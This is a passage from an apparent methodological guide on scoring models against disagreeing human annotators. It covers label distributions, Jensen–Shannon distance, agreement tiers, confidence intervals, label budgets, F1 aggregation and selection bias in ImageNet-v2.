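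*Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measures to people and models. On Slovenian tweets, annotators who saw a tweet twice gave it the same label 88% of the time, and two different annotators agreed 79% of the time. The model's accuracy was 80%, about the same as the agreement between two annotators.

Agreement between annotators is a useful benchmark for a model, but a model can exceed it, contrary to what Kralj Novak and colleagues argue. If annotators split 60–40 on an item, two picked at random agree 52% of the time, while a model that gives the majority answer agrees with 60% of them. On English YouTube comments, the researchers' model had an accuracy of 83%, compared with 78% between annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for both, so the model's lead in accuracy may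 come from how common each label was.

### Fresh labels

A human baseline scored against the old answer key is still affected by that key's errors. Collecting more votes per item makes the majority label more reliable, which raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. If people split 60–40 on an item, the majority of 25 votes matches the more common view 85% of the time, and the majority of 100 votes matches it about 97% of the time. At the rate ChaosNLI paid, 25 new labels on each of 100 comments would cost about $125.

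*Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) lists ChaosNLI scores for the best model and for Nie and colleagues' second crowd of annotators, against both the old and the new labels.

| Sentence pairs | Answer key | Second crowd | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Original labels | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| SNLI | Majority of a hundred | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | Original labels | 66.0% | 67.4% |
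| MNLI | Majority of a hundred | 86.0% | 63.5% |

The best model appears to do as well as the crowd on the original MNLI labels, and an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the items were too unreliable to test anything. With better labels, the crowd's score rises 20 points and the model's falls four. Noise in the original labels had made it hard to see how often the models missed an answer that most people shared. If the crowd's score had stayed near 66%, the problem would have been the items themselves.

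Part of the model's shortfall may come from the new annotators' different standards. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 extra sentence pairs, each with ten of the new labels. Its accuracy on the 500 held-out MNLI pairs rose from 60.4% to 69.0% against the new labels and fell from 67.0% to 64.6% against the old ones. It still scored far below the crowd.

### The random-label control

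A third check is whether contested labels contain any information. *Agreeing to Disagree* trained BERT on tweets that had split annotators 3–2, then replaced the majority labels with random ones and trained it again. The paper tested both versions on balanced sets of tweets from all three tiers.

| Training tweets | F1 with majority labels on the 3–2 tweets | F1 with random labels on the 3–2 tweets |
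|---|---|---|
| 3–2 only | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| All three tiers | 0.745 | 0.719 |

The classifier scored 0.505 when trained on random labels, about the same as guessing. It scored 0.639 with the real labels, so the annotators had not labelled purely at random. The difference shrinks as cleaner tweets are added to the training set, because the classifier can then learn from those instead.

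The control is good evidence that the tier isn't all noise. It doesn't show that any particular label is reliable, or that the ceiling is high. If each label had only a 60% chance of matching popular opinion, a classifier could still learn more from 900 of them than from 900 random labels. A failed control would also be hard to interpret, because the classifier might have been too weak to learn from good labels.

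### Scoring against the label distribution

Instead of asking whether the model picked the winning label, an evaluator can compare the model's probabilities with the shares of the vote. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D = √( H(m) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2 )

Here p is the human label distribution, q is the model's, m is the average of the two, and H is entropy in bits. Papers usually write an equivalent formula using Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

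If three of five annotators called a comment offensive, p is (0.6, 0.4). For a model that is 95% sure the comment is offensive, q is (0.95, 0.05) and the average m is (0.775, 0.225). The entropies are 0.971 for p, 0.286 for q and 0.769 for m. Subtracting the mean of the first two from the third gives 0.769 − 0.629 = 0.14, and the square root of that is the Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.37. A second model that gives "offensive" a probability of 45% has a distance of only 0.13. Yet when accuracy is measured against the majority label, the first model is right and the second is wrong.

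JSD can mean the Jensen–Shannon distance or its square, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reports the distance and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the divergence, so the first model's answer would have a JSD of 0.37 in *SHALA-LLM* and 0.14 in the other paper.

Neither number means much without a human baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of models had an average divergence of 0.39 from the human labels, slightly more than the humans' divergence of 0.35 from one another and well below a randomised model's 0.69. GPT-5 alone had 0.47. Small numbers of votes also inflate the score. If people divide 60–40, a model that gives exactly those probabilities will have an average distance of 0.16 from the votes of five annotators, but only about 0.03 from the votes of a hundred.

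A model can also improve its distance without learning anything about the items. Zhang and colleagues applied one fixed adjustment that made RoBERTa less confident about every MNLI pair. Its average distance fell from 0.308 to 0.233, while its accuracy stayed at 60.4%. (They call the measure a divergence, but its values are so large next to their other figures that it must be the distance.) To catch this, an evaluator can check whether the model is more uncertain on items that annotators disagree on more, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* does by correlating the entropies of human and model labels. As a further safeguard for models trained on label distributions, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) builds the training distributions from 80 of 100 annotators and scores the models against the other 20.

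The distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of annotators' votes should replace accuracy when people have good reasons to differ, each item has dozens of votes, and someone will use those probabilities to estimate opinion. An evaluation can also use both measures on the same test set. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores models against majority labels on the questions where annotators mostly agreed, and against the full distribution on the rest.

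### Scoring one decision against every annotator

Many systems show people only a decision, not a probability. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, so even if a model predicts a 60–40 split perfectly, at least 40% of people will disagree with its decision. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores the model's single decision against each annotator's own label.

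They first try to remove slips. An annotator's primary label is the one that person would choose most often if they judged the same item many times. If annotators contradict themselves on a share r of repeated yes-or-no judgments, the chance that any one label differs from the primary label is

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues tried the method on Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each marked as toxic or not by four to ten people. Annotators had labelled about 100,000 items twice. In one band of disputed comments they contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f 17.6%. If 60% of the votes on such a comment are "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels that are "toxic" is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or 65%. The correction makes opinion look less divided, because slips push votes towards an even split. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels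 per comment from the corrected distribution and counted each as a separate right answer.

| Model | Scored against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Actual toxicity classifier | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
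| Actual toxicity classifier | Individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, and random guessing scores 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's "toxic" answers that match the label, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the model correctly predicts. Even the perfect predictor, which always gives the majority's answer, correctly predicts only half of the individual "toxic" labels, because the other half belong to comments that most annotators considered harmless.

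The table also separates the classifier's own failures from the effects of annotator disagreement. The classifier's recall of 0.499 is as good as the perfect predictor's, so its low recall on individual labels doesn't show that it is weak. Its precision is 0.514 where 0.774 was possible, so it raises many false alarms that disagreement doesn't explain. The ROC AUC figures are harder to compare because the perfect predictor gives only yes or no, while the classifier can rank comments by confidence.

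After the same adjustment, a model that always matched the majority of annotators had an accuracy of 62.6% on the credibility of news articles and 79.5% on adult content. The adjustment had less effect on tasks with clearer answers, where accuracy was 99.7% on the meanings of ambiguous words and 91.1% on small photographs.

These ceilings are estimates. A second way of estimating slips, for datasets without repeated labels, gives the perfect predictor a ROC AUC of 0.806 on Jigsaw instead of 0.734. Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times. It closed only 27% of the accuracy gap between the raw labels and the annotators' most frequent labels, so slips probably still make the ceiling look somewhat lower than it is.

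### Missing information and differences of opinion

A model may need to respond differently to two comments that both split annotators 60–40. Khurana and colleagues call an item ambiguous if it lacks information readers need, and polyphonic if informed readers hold different valid views of it, though an item can be both.

| Type of item | Example from hate speech | What a good model does | Suitable score |
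|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A threat to "take this b\*tch out", which may refer to a dog | Identifies the possible readings | Whether it finds the readings or asks |
| Polyphonic | "I hate boomers" | Gives the different views and recognises why people hold them | Distance from the label distribution |
| Both | "Wow, they are such a great community" | Asks what the writer meant and gives the views on each reading | Both of these |
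| Neither | An open call to exclude a group from society | Gives the one answer | Accuracy |

The last column goes further than Khurana and colleagues, who found that none of 64 papers explicitly tested whether models can tell the two types apart. Jensen–Shannon distance can't tell them apart. On an ambiguous item, the votes mostly reflect people's guesses about the missing facts, and a model that reproduces those guesses is less useful than one that asks for the facts, such as whether the writer has a dog.

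An evaluator can sort the items by supplying the missing information and collecting new labels. If annotators split 3–2 on a tweet but agree 5–0 once they can read the whole thread, the tweet was ambiguous, whereas if they still split 3–2, they probably hold different views. In a related comparison, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how people's labels change between textual and visual versions of the entailment task.

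A wrong answer on an ambiguous item is weak evidence about a model that had to choose one label and could not ask for context. If the finished system will also receive tweets without their threads, the evaluator should give the model a "can't tell" option and test whether the model uses it.

### When a random model passes

Low human agreement can also make a useless model look adequate. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, agreement falls by less than a margin:

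margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The margin is wider where people disagree more, so that the test can work on subjective tasks. A model that labels at random, using each label as often as people do, lowers agreement by about two thirds, because it belongs to two of the three pairs of annotators. If human agreement is 0.20, the loss is 0.13 and the margin is 0.08, so the random model fails. If human agreement is 0.05, the loss is only 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the random model passes.

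Simulations by Omar and colleagues show the same pattern:

| Human agreement | How often a random model passes |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Never |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6–12% of runs |
| Below 0.05 | 62–92% of runs |

They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and it seems to work well there. On a set of photographs with known answers, eight of the nine model set-ups that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

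The evaluator should run this test on the full set of items, including contested ones, and not on a 3–2 tier alone. By definition, only 40% of the pairs among the five annotators agree on a 3–2 item, which gives an alpha of about −0.2 when the two labels are equally common. Random labels would raise agreement in that tier, so the random model would pass easily.

### Dropping contested items or keeping them

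The best argument for dropping contested items is that they barely distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose a gold label has a 60% chance of matching popular opinion, and the models' mistakes are unrelated to the labels' errors. A model that predicts popular opinion correctly 90% of the time will score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and one that does so 80% of the time will score 56%. The ten-point difference between the models shrinks to two, so the evaluator would need very many such items to detect it.

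But Gordon and colleagues object that filtering out these items removes the most challenging cases and hides views that users hold, while the same kinds of comments keep arriving after release. A platform also can't easily set such comments aside in advance, since BERT did poorly at telling ambiguous tweets from clear ones in preliminary experiments for *Agreeing to Disagree*. Dropping the bare-majority pairs from MNLI would also have hidden the 22-point gap between the best model and the crowd.

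The argument for dropping items with a 3–2 vote is an argument against scoring them by majority. It is strongest when the task has a right answer, the evaluator only wants to rank models, and there is no money for more labels. The evaluator can then reasonably leave these items out of the ranking, provided they say so and publish the items with their votes. In subjective tasks such as moderation, the evaluator should keep them and spend the labelling budget on a random sample of contested items, where an extra vote is far more useful than a sixth vote on a comment that five people already agree about.

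## How precise each score is and how to combine them

A test that keeps contested items usually has few of them, so the scores on those items are imprecise. In the invented example, annotators split 3–2 on 150 of the 1,000 comments. Model B scores 68% on those comments and model A scores 60%, but with so few comments, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### The margin of error in each tier

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. When every answer is either right or wrong, a score s on n items has a standard error of

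SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval of s ± 1.96 × SE. For model A on the contested comments, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, which gives an interval of ±7.8 points.

| Agreement tier | Comments | Model A | Model B | B's lead (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 95.0% ± 1.7 | 92.0% ± 2.2 | −3.0 | −2.11 |
| 4–1 | 250 | 80.0% ± 5.0 | 84.0% ± 4.5 | +4.0 | 1.17 |
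| 3–2 | 150 | 60.0% ± 7.8 | 68.0% ± 7.5 | +8.0 | 1.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 86.0% ± 2.2 | 86.4% ± 2.1 | +0.4 | 0.26 |

The last column is B's lead divided by √(SE_A² + SE_B²), a formula that treats the two scores as independent. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The largest gap, eight points on the contested comments, is not significant. If the models were equally good on those comments, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. A's three-point lead on the unanimous comments is significant because that tier has four times as many comments and both scores are close to 100%.

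To claim that disagreement affects the two models differently, an evaluator has to test the change in B's lead between clear and contested comments. That change is 11 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so z is 1.93, just short of significance. The scores therefore don't establish that the models differ on clear comments but not on contested ones.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that this approximation usually makes intervals far too narrow on small tests, and advises against using it below a few hundred items. The choice of formula makes almost no difference for A's 90 correct answers out of 150. But if a model gets 29 of 30 items right, the normal formula gives an interval from 90% to 103%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 83% to 99%.

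The formula also assumes that the items are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for this grouping. Comments from the same thread could also make the formula's standard error too small, especially in a small tier where a few heated threads supply most of the items.

### Comparing two models on the same comments

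Both models answered the same 150 contested comments, and some of those comments are probably hard for both. A paired test makes use of this. For each comment, the evaluator subtracts A's score from B's, which gives 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. If d stands for these differences, then

SE_paired = √( Var(d) / n ) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the comments. With r = 0, this is the same as the unpaired formula. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the eight-point gap falls from 5.5 points to 3.9, and z rises from 1.45 to 2.05. The same gap is now significant.

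Readers can't calculate r from the tier scores alone, so they can't run this test from a published table. B got 12 more contested comments right than A. B alone could have been right on 41 and A alone on 29, which gives a z of 1.44, or the counts could have been 20 and 8, which gives a z of 2.31. With counts as small as 20 and 8, an exact test is safer. The chance that 28 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20–8 is 3.6%.

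In a yes-or-no task, two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so only the comments on which they differ affect the comparison. Dorner and Hardt point out that the labels on the other comments can be arbitrarily inaccurate. An evaluator choosing between two models could therefore collect extra votes on 28 comments instead of 150, although those votes would be less useful for comparing other models later.

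Because the correlation varies from pair to pair, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that one error bar per model can't settle every comparison on a leaderboard. It is better to publish each model's result on every item, so that anyone can run paired tests. In *evalci*, a software package for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This correction matters even more when every model also has several tier scores.

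Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ at the 5% level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

For the eight-point lead, that is about 560 contested comments if r is 0 and 280 if r is 0.5. Since only 15% of the comments in the example are contested, the whole test set would need roughly 3,700 or 1,900 comments. If a model's answers vary from run to run, asking it each question several times and averaging the scores also helps. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

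### Comments in the wrong tier

With five votes per comment, comments often end up in the wrong tier, and the intervals above don't account for this error. The table shows which tiers comments end up in when a known share of people would choose the more popular label.

| Share who would choose the popular label | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% | 26% |
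| 60% | 9% | 34% | 58% |

If people divide 80–20 on a comment, five annotators will split 4–1 less than half the time. The comment will land in the unanimous tier about a third of the time and in the contested tier about a quarter of the time.

This blurs the differences between tiers. Suppose a test set has 500 clear comments, on which 90% of people agree, and 500 divided ones, on which 60% do. A model identifies the popular view on 95% of the clear comments and 65% of the divided ones. The evaluator sorts the comments by five votes each but scores the model against a reliable answer key, to leave out label errors.

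| Agreement tier | Clear comments | Divided comments | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 295 | 44 | 91% |
| 4–1 | 164 | 168 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 41 | 288 | 69% |

The measured gap is 22 points, while the true gap is 30. The 80% in the middle row is an average over clear and divided comments in nearly equal numbers. It could be mistaken for a result on moderately difficult comments, but this test set doesn't contain any.

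Scoring the model against the majority of the same five votes adds another error in the opposite direction. Wrong gold labels are most common in the 3–2 tier and lower the score there, so the measured gap could be too small or too large. Many of the 3–2 comments would also show more agreement in a fresh set of votes, an effect known as regression to the mean.

More votes reduce sorting errors. With five votes per comment, if a comment is sorted as clear when at least four votes agree, 8% of the clear comments and 42% of the divided ones are put in the wrong group. With 25 votes and a threshold of 19, the error rates are about 1% and 7%.

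### More comments or more labels per comment

An evaluator with a budget of 5,000 labels has to choose between precise scores and tiers with few misplaced comments. The table assumes that 15% of the comments count as contested and that a model scores 60% on them.

| Labels per comment | Comments | Contested comments | 95% interval | Divided comments on the wrong side of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
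| 1 | 5,000 | Unknown | None | No tiers possible |
| 5 | 1,000 | 150 | ±7.8 points | 42% |
| 25 | 200 | 30 | ±17.5 points | 7% |

For an overall ranking of two models, Dorner and Hardt's proof supports the top row. In a simplified version of their argument, each label is right with probability q and the models' errors are independent of the label errors, so a true lead of ε shrinks on average to (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels per item makes the answer key more accurate, which enlarges the measured lead by a factor of at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it is a better use of the same number of labels.

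They make exceptions when someone needs a model's exact accuracy, when new items are expensive to find, or when label errors favour the worse model. Agreement tiers are another exception.

Two other papers also support spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating n documents once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) uses a few of a panel's labels to predict how the panel will vote. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional speech, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on a smaller set in all 15 budget settings tested.

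The answer changes when the evaluator compares a model with the whole label distribution. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated annotators based on real datasets, a model that answers as the annotators do, and a worse model with added noise. They then looked for the fewest labels needed to tell the two models apart.

| Simulated data | Accuracy: total labels | Labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Labels per item |
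|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy against the most common label worked best with one or two labels per item on every dataset except one, which has twelve possible answers. Total variation, which compares full distributions, worked best with dozens or hundreds.

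The small budgets in the total variation columns may be too small for testing real models. A thousand labels at 120 per comment cover only eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per tweet cover one. A test this small works in the simulation because the worse model has noise on every item. A real model may fail mainly on sarcasm or reclaimed slurs, and eight comments might include neither. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check the results by collecting new data.

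Summarising this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise that three to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion, and that evaluators often need more than ten. For majority-vote accuracy, they too recommend more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, similarly found that in simulations with numerical ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error.

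Most of these calculations treat every label as a separate draw from the population. But the same person labels many items, and one strict annotator can push hundreds of comments from 5–0 to 4–1. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling annotators as well as items. For comments labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The advice to buy one label per item therefore depends on having many annotators. If one person labels all 5,000 comments, adding more comments won't average out that person's habits.

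For a test with agreement tiers, five labels per comment is a reasonable compromise, provided the evaluator doesn't draw strong conclusions from the 4–1 tier. Dorner and Hardt suggest starting any new test by collecting several labels per item on a small sample. Collecting 25 labels on each of 100 random comments would show how divided opinion is, and therefore how inaccurately five votes are likely to sort the remaining comments into tiers.

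### Weighting the tiers

The overall score is a weighted average of the tier scores. An evaluator can choose other weights w_k, as long as they add up to 1, and the new total has a standard error of

SE_total = √( Σ w_k² SE_k² )

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) weights each stratum by its share of the full dataset, not its share of the annotated sample. This corrects for oversampling. On the *Agreeing to Disagree* tweets, the correction raises GPT-4o's accuracy from about 81% (with the finished dataset's mix of tiers) to about 87% (with the estimated mix in the original pool).

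For a decision, the right weight for each tier is its share of the comments that the model will handle. A platform that uses a model only for comments that users have reported or appealed will probably see a higher share of disputed comments. To estimate the shares, the evaluator can draw a random sample of the comments that the model will handle and have five people label each one under the original instructions. The table applies four sets of weights to the invented example.

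| Weights for 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 (the test set) | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| 40/30/30 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Equal thirds | 0.783 | 0.813 |

With slightly more unanimous comments than in the test set, A scores higher. With the 40/30/30 mix, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.82, and B leads by 2.4 points. However, 30% of the weight in each total now comes from just 150 comments, and the unpaired z for the gap is only 1.18. Reweighting also assumes that the model will do as well on the platform's contested comments as on the test's, which is doubtful if one set is about elections and the other about football.

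Equal weights describe a population in which a third of the comments are contested. Unless the evaluator can name such a population, the average has no clear meaning. It also depends on how many tiers there are. If the evaluator merges the 4–1 and 3–2 tiers, A scores 0.725 on the merged tier, and its equal-weight average rises from 0.783 to 0.838 even though its answers haven't changed. The total weighted by the test set's own shares stays at 0.860.

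Strata can also make the overall score more precise. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance formula for samples in which the evaluator fixes the number of items from each stratum. If the tier sizes in the example had been fixed this way, A's overall interval would be ±2.0 points instead of ±2.2. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) finds larger gains on some image datasets and modest ones on others. But an evaluator learns the vote counts only after the items are labeled, so they would have to base the strata on something available earlier, such as the agreement of several classifiers.

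### Why F1 does not combine

The weighted total works for accuracy because every comment counts once. F1 depends on the mix of labels as well as on the model. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes it as

F1 = 2 / (1/a + 1/precision), with precision = aφ / (aφ + (1 − b)(1 − φ))

F1 can differ between tiers even when a model performs equally well on both, because F1 depends on the share of comments that are offensive. In the rescored sample from OffensEval, 15% of the unanimous (5–0) tweets and 61% of the 4–1 tweets were offensive. A model that, in both tiers, catches 80% of offensive tweets and leaves alone 90% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.68 on the unanimous tweets and 0.86 on the 4–1 tweets.

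Macro-F1 moves less, from 0.80 to 0.84, but *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that it too depends on the class mix. Balanced accuracy, the average of a and b, is 0.85 in both tiers, so it is the better score for comparing them.

Averaging F1 across tiers is a separate problem. Suppose we test the same model on 600 comments with unanimous labels, 15% of them offensive, and 400 without, 60% of them offensive.

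| Comments | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 unanimous | 72 | 18 | 51 | 0.68 |
| 400 others | 192 | 48 | 16 | 0.86 |
| All 1,000 | 264 | 66 | 67 | 0.80 |

The F1 score on all the comments together is 0.80, but averaging the two tiers' F1 scores, weighted by number of comments, gives 0.75. F1 is twice the number of comments caught, divided by that same figure plus the number of missed comments and false alarms. The overall F1 is the average of the tiers' scores weighted by this denominator, which is 213 for the unanimous comments and 448 for the others. The others therefore get 68% of the weight, although they are only 40% of the comments. Because the denominator includes the model's errors, two models tested on the same comments would get different weights. For this reason, *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) describes F-measure results as relative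 to a fictitious distribution.

The remedy is to scale each tier's counts to its intended weight, add them up, and calculate F1 once from the totals. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) notes that this gives nearly the same result as averaging the separate F1 scores when the evaluation sets have similar data, but agreement tiers often have very different class mixes.

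Balanced accuracy needs the same treatment. *aggmetrics* (2026) points out that its pooled value can fall outside the range of the separate values when scores are combined over classes, and the same can happen with tiers. Suppose one tier has 90 offensive comments and 10 harmless ones, and a model catches 90% of the offensive comments and clears 50% of the harmless ones. In another tier, with 10 offensive comments and 90 harmless ones, it catches 50% and clears 90%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.70 in each tier, so any weighted average of the two scores is also 0.70, but pooling the counts gives 0.86.

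## Bias from selecting items on noisy votes or on model errors

With five votes per comment, comments often land in the wrong agreement tier, which makes differences between the tiers' scores harder to see. The same noise does more harm when the votes are used to choose test items, because some of the chosen items will have got their vote count by luck, and the recorded votes can't show which ones. Choosing items because a model failed on them causes a similar bias and also raises the share of items with wrong gold labels.

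### Lucky coins and lucky votes

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from pile B that match pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. On the recorded flips, these coins look identical to those in pile A, but they will average five heads in another ten flips. This is regression to the mean, in which items picked for an extreme result on a noisy measurement tend to look less extreme on the next one.

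Votes behave the same way. In the earlier example of 500 clear comments (90% agreement) and 500 divided ones (60%), five votes per comment put 339 comments in the 5–0 tier. A sixth person would agree with the label on only about 86% of those. If five new people voted on every comment, only about half of the 5–0 comments and about half of the 3–2 comments would return to the same tier.

How far an item regresses toward the mean depends on the pool it came from. A comment with a 5–0 vote has a 98% chance of being clear if 90% of the comments in its pool are clear, but only a 43% chance if 10% are. Two test sets with identical vote counts can therefore differ in how much people really agree on their items.

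### Why ImageNet-v2 was harder than ImageNet

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2, a second test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. A new test set can show whether years of work on the old one produced classifiers that do well only on the old images. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original test set, and the cause was unclear.

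ImageNet's builders gathered candidate photographs from the web and kept those that a convincing majority of annotators accepted as showing the labelled object. Recht and colleagues collected new images from Flickr and had about ten annotators judge each of them and each of a sample of the original images. They called the share of annotators who accepted an image its selection frequency. For each class, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.

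The matching seemed to work, since the average selection frequency was 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. But the original images had already passed one round of checking, while the Flickr pool was unfiltered and probably contained many more doubtful images. If an original image and a Flickr image both had a recorded frequency of 75%, the original's true frequency was probably higher and the Flickr image's was probably lower.

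Engstrom and colleagues calculate the effect in a simplified model. Let s be the share of all possible annotators who would accept an image. In the pool, s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with an average of α / (α + β). In the original set it follows Beta(α + 1, β), which leans higher. If a builder matches the two sets using n votes per image, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

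new set = n / (n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Beta(α, β)

The first part is the distribution the builder wanted, and the second is the unfiltered pool.

In this model, keeping each image with a probability proportional to its true acceptance rate s would give exactly the right set, but the builder has to estimate s from votes. If k of n annotators accept an image, the best estimate of s is (α + k) / (α + β + n), which averages (α + ns) / (α + β + n) over many sets of votes. The ns term favours good images, as intended, but the α term is the same for every image, so selecting on the estimate also adds a random sample of the pool.

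With ten annotators and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set is a mixture of 71% the intended distribution and 29% the pool. The intended distribution averages 60% and the pool averages 50%, so the new set averages 57%.

| Annotators per image | Intended distribution | Source pool | True average in the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 57.1% |
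| 40 | 91% | 9% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 59.6% |

In every row the recorded votes would average 60%, because the builder matched on them. Adding more images doesn't help either, since the weights depend on the number of votes per image, not the number of images.

### Voting again on the images

To measure the real difference, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per image. Each annotator saw a grid of 48 images that mixed original images, ImageNet-v2 images, other Flickr images and a few controls from the wrong class, without being told where each image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. ImageNet-v2 was therefore more than four points lower, although it had been two points higher in the earlier votes.

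Both averages are much higher than the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. The change in workers could also have affected the gap between the sets, so they also looked for the bias in the original votes. They repeated the matching with five annotators per image and held out the remaining votes. For the images selected this way, the five votes gave an average selection frequency two to three points higher than the held-out votes did. Using five annotators instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts.

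To find out how much of the accuracy drop came from this difference, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet-v2 images so that their selection frequencies had the same distribution as the originals', then recalculated each classifier's accuracy. Even 40 votes contain some noise, so they also tried two corrections. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time. The other fits curves to the true frequencies and treats the votes as random draws from them.

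| Method | Accuracy drop still unexplained |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with 40 new votes per image | 5.7 points |
| The same, with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fitted curves for the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the new images being less recognisable. The exact figure depends on the choice of curves, but all three methods cut the gap by at least half. The remaining 3.6 points may still include some bias, because the calculation does not account for some annotators accepting more images than others. These points could also reflect real differences between the photographs, or classifiers that had adapted to the old test.

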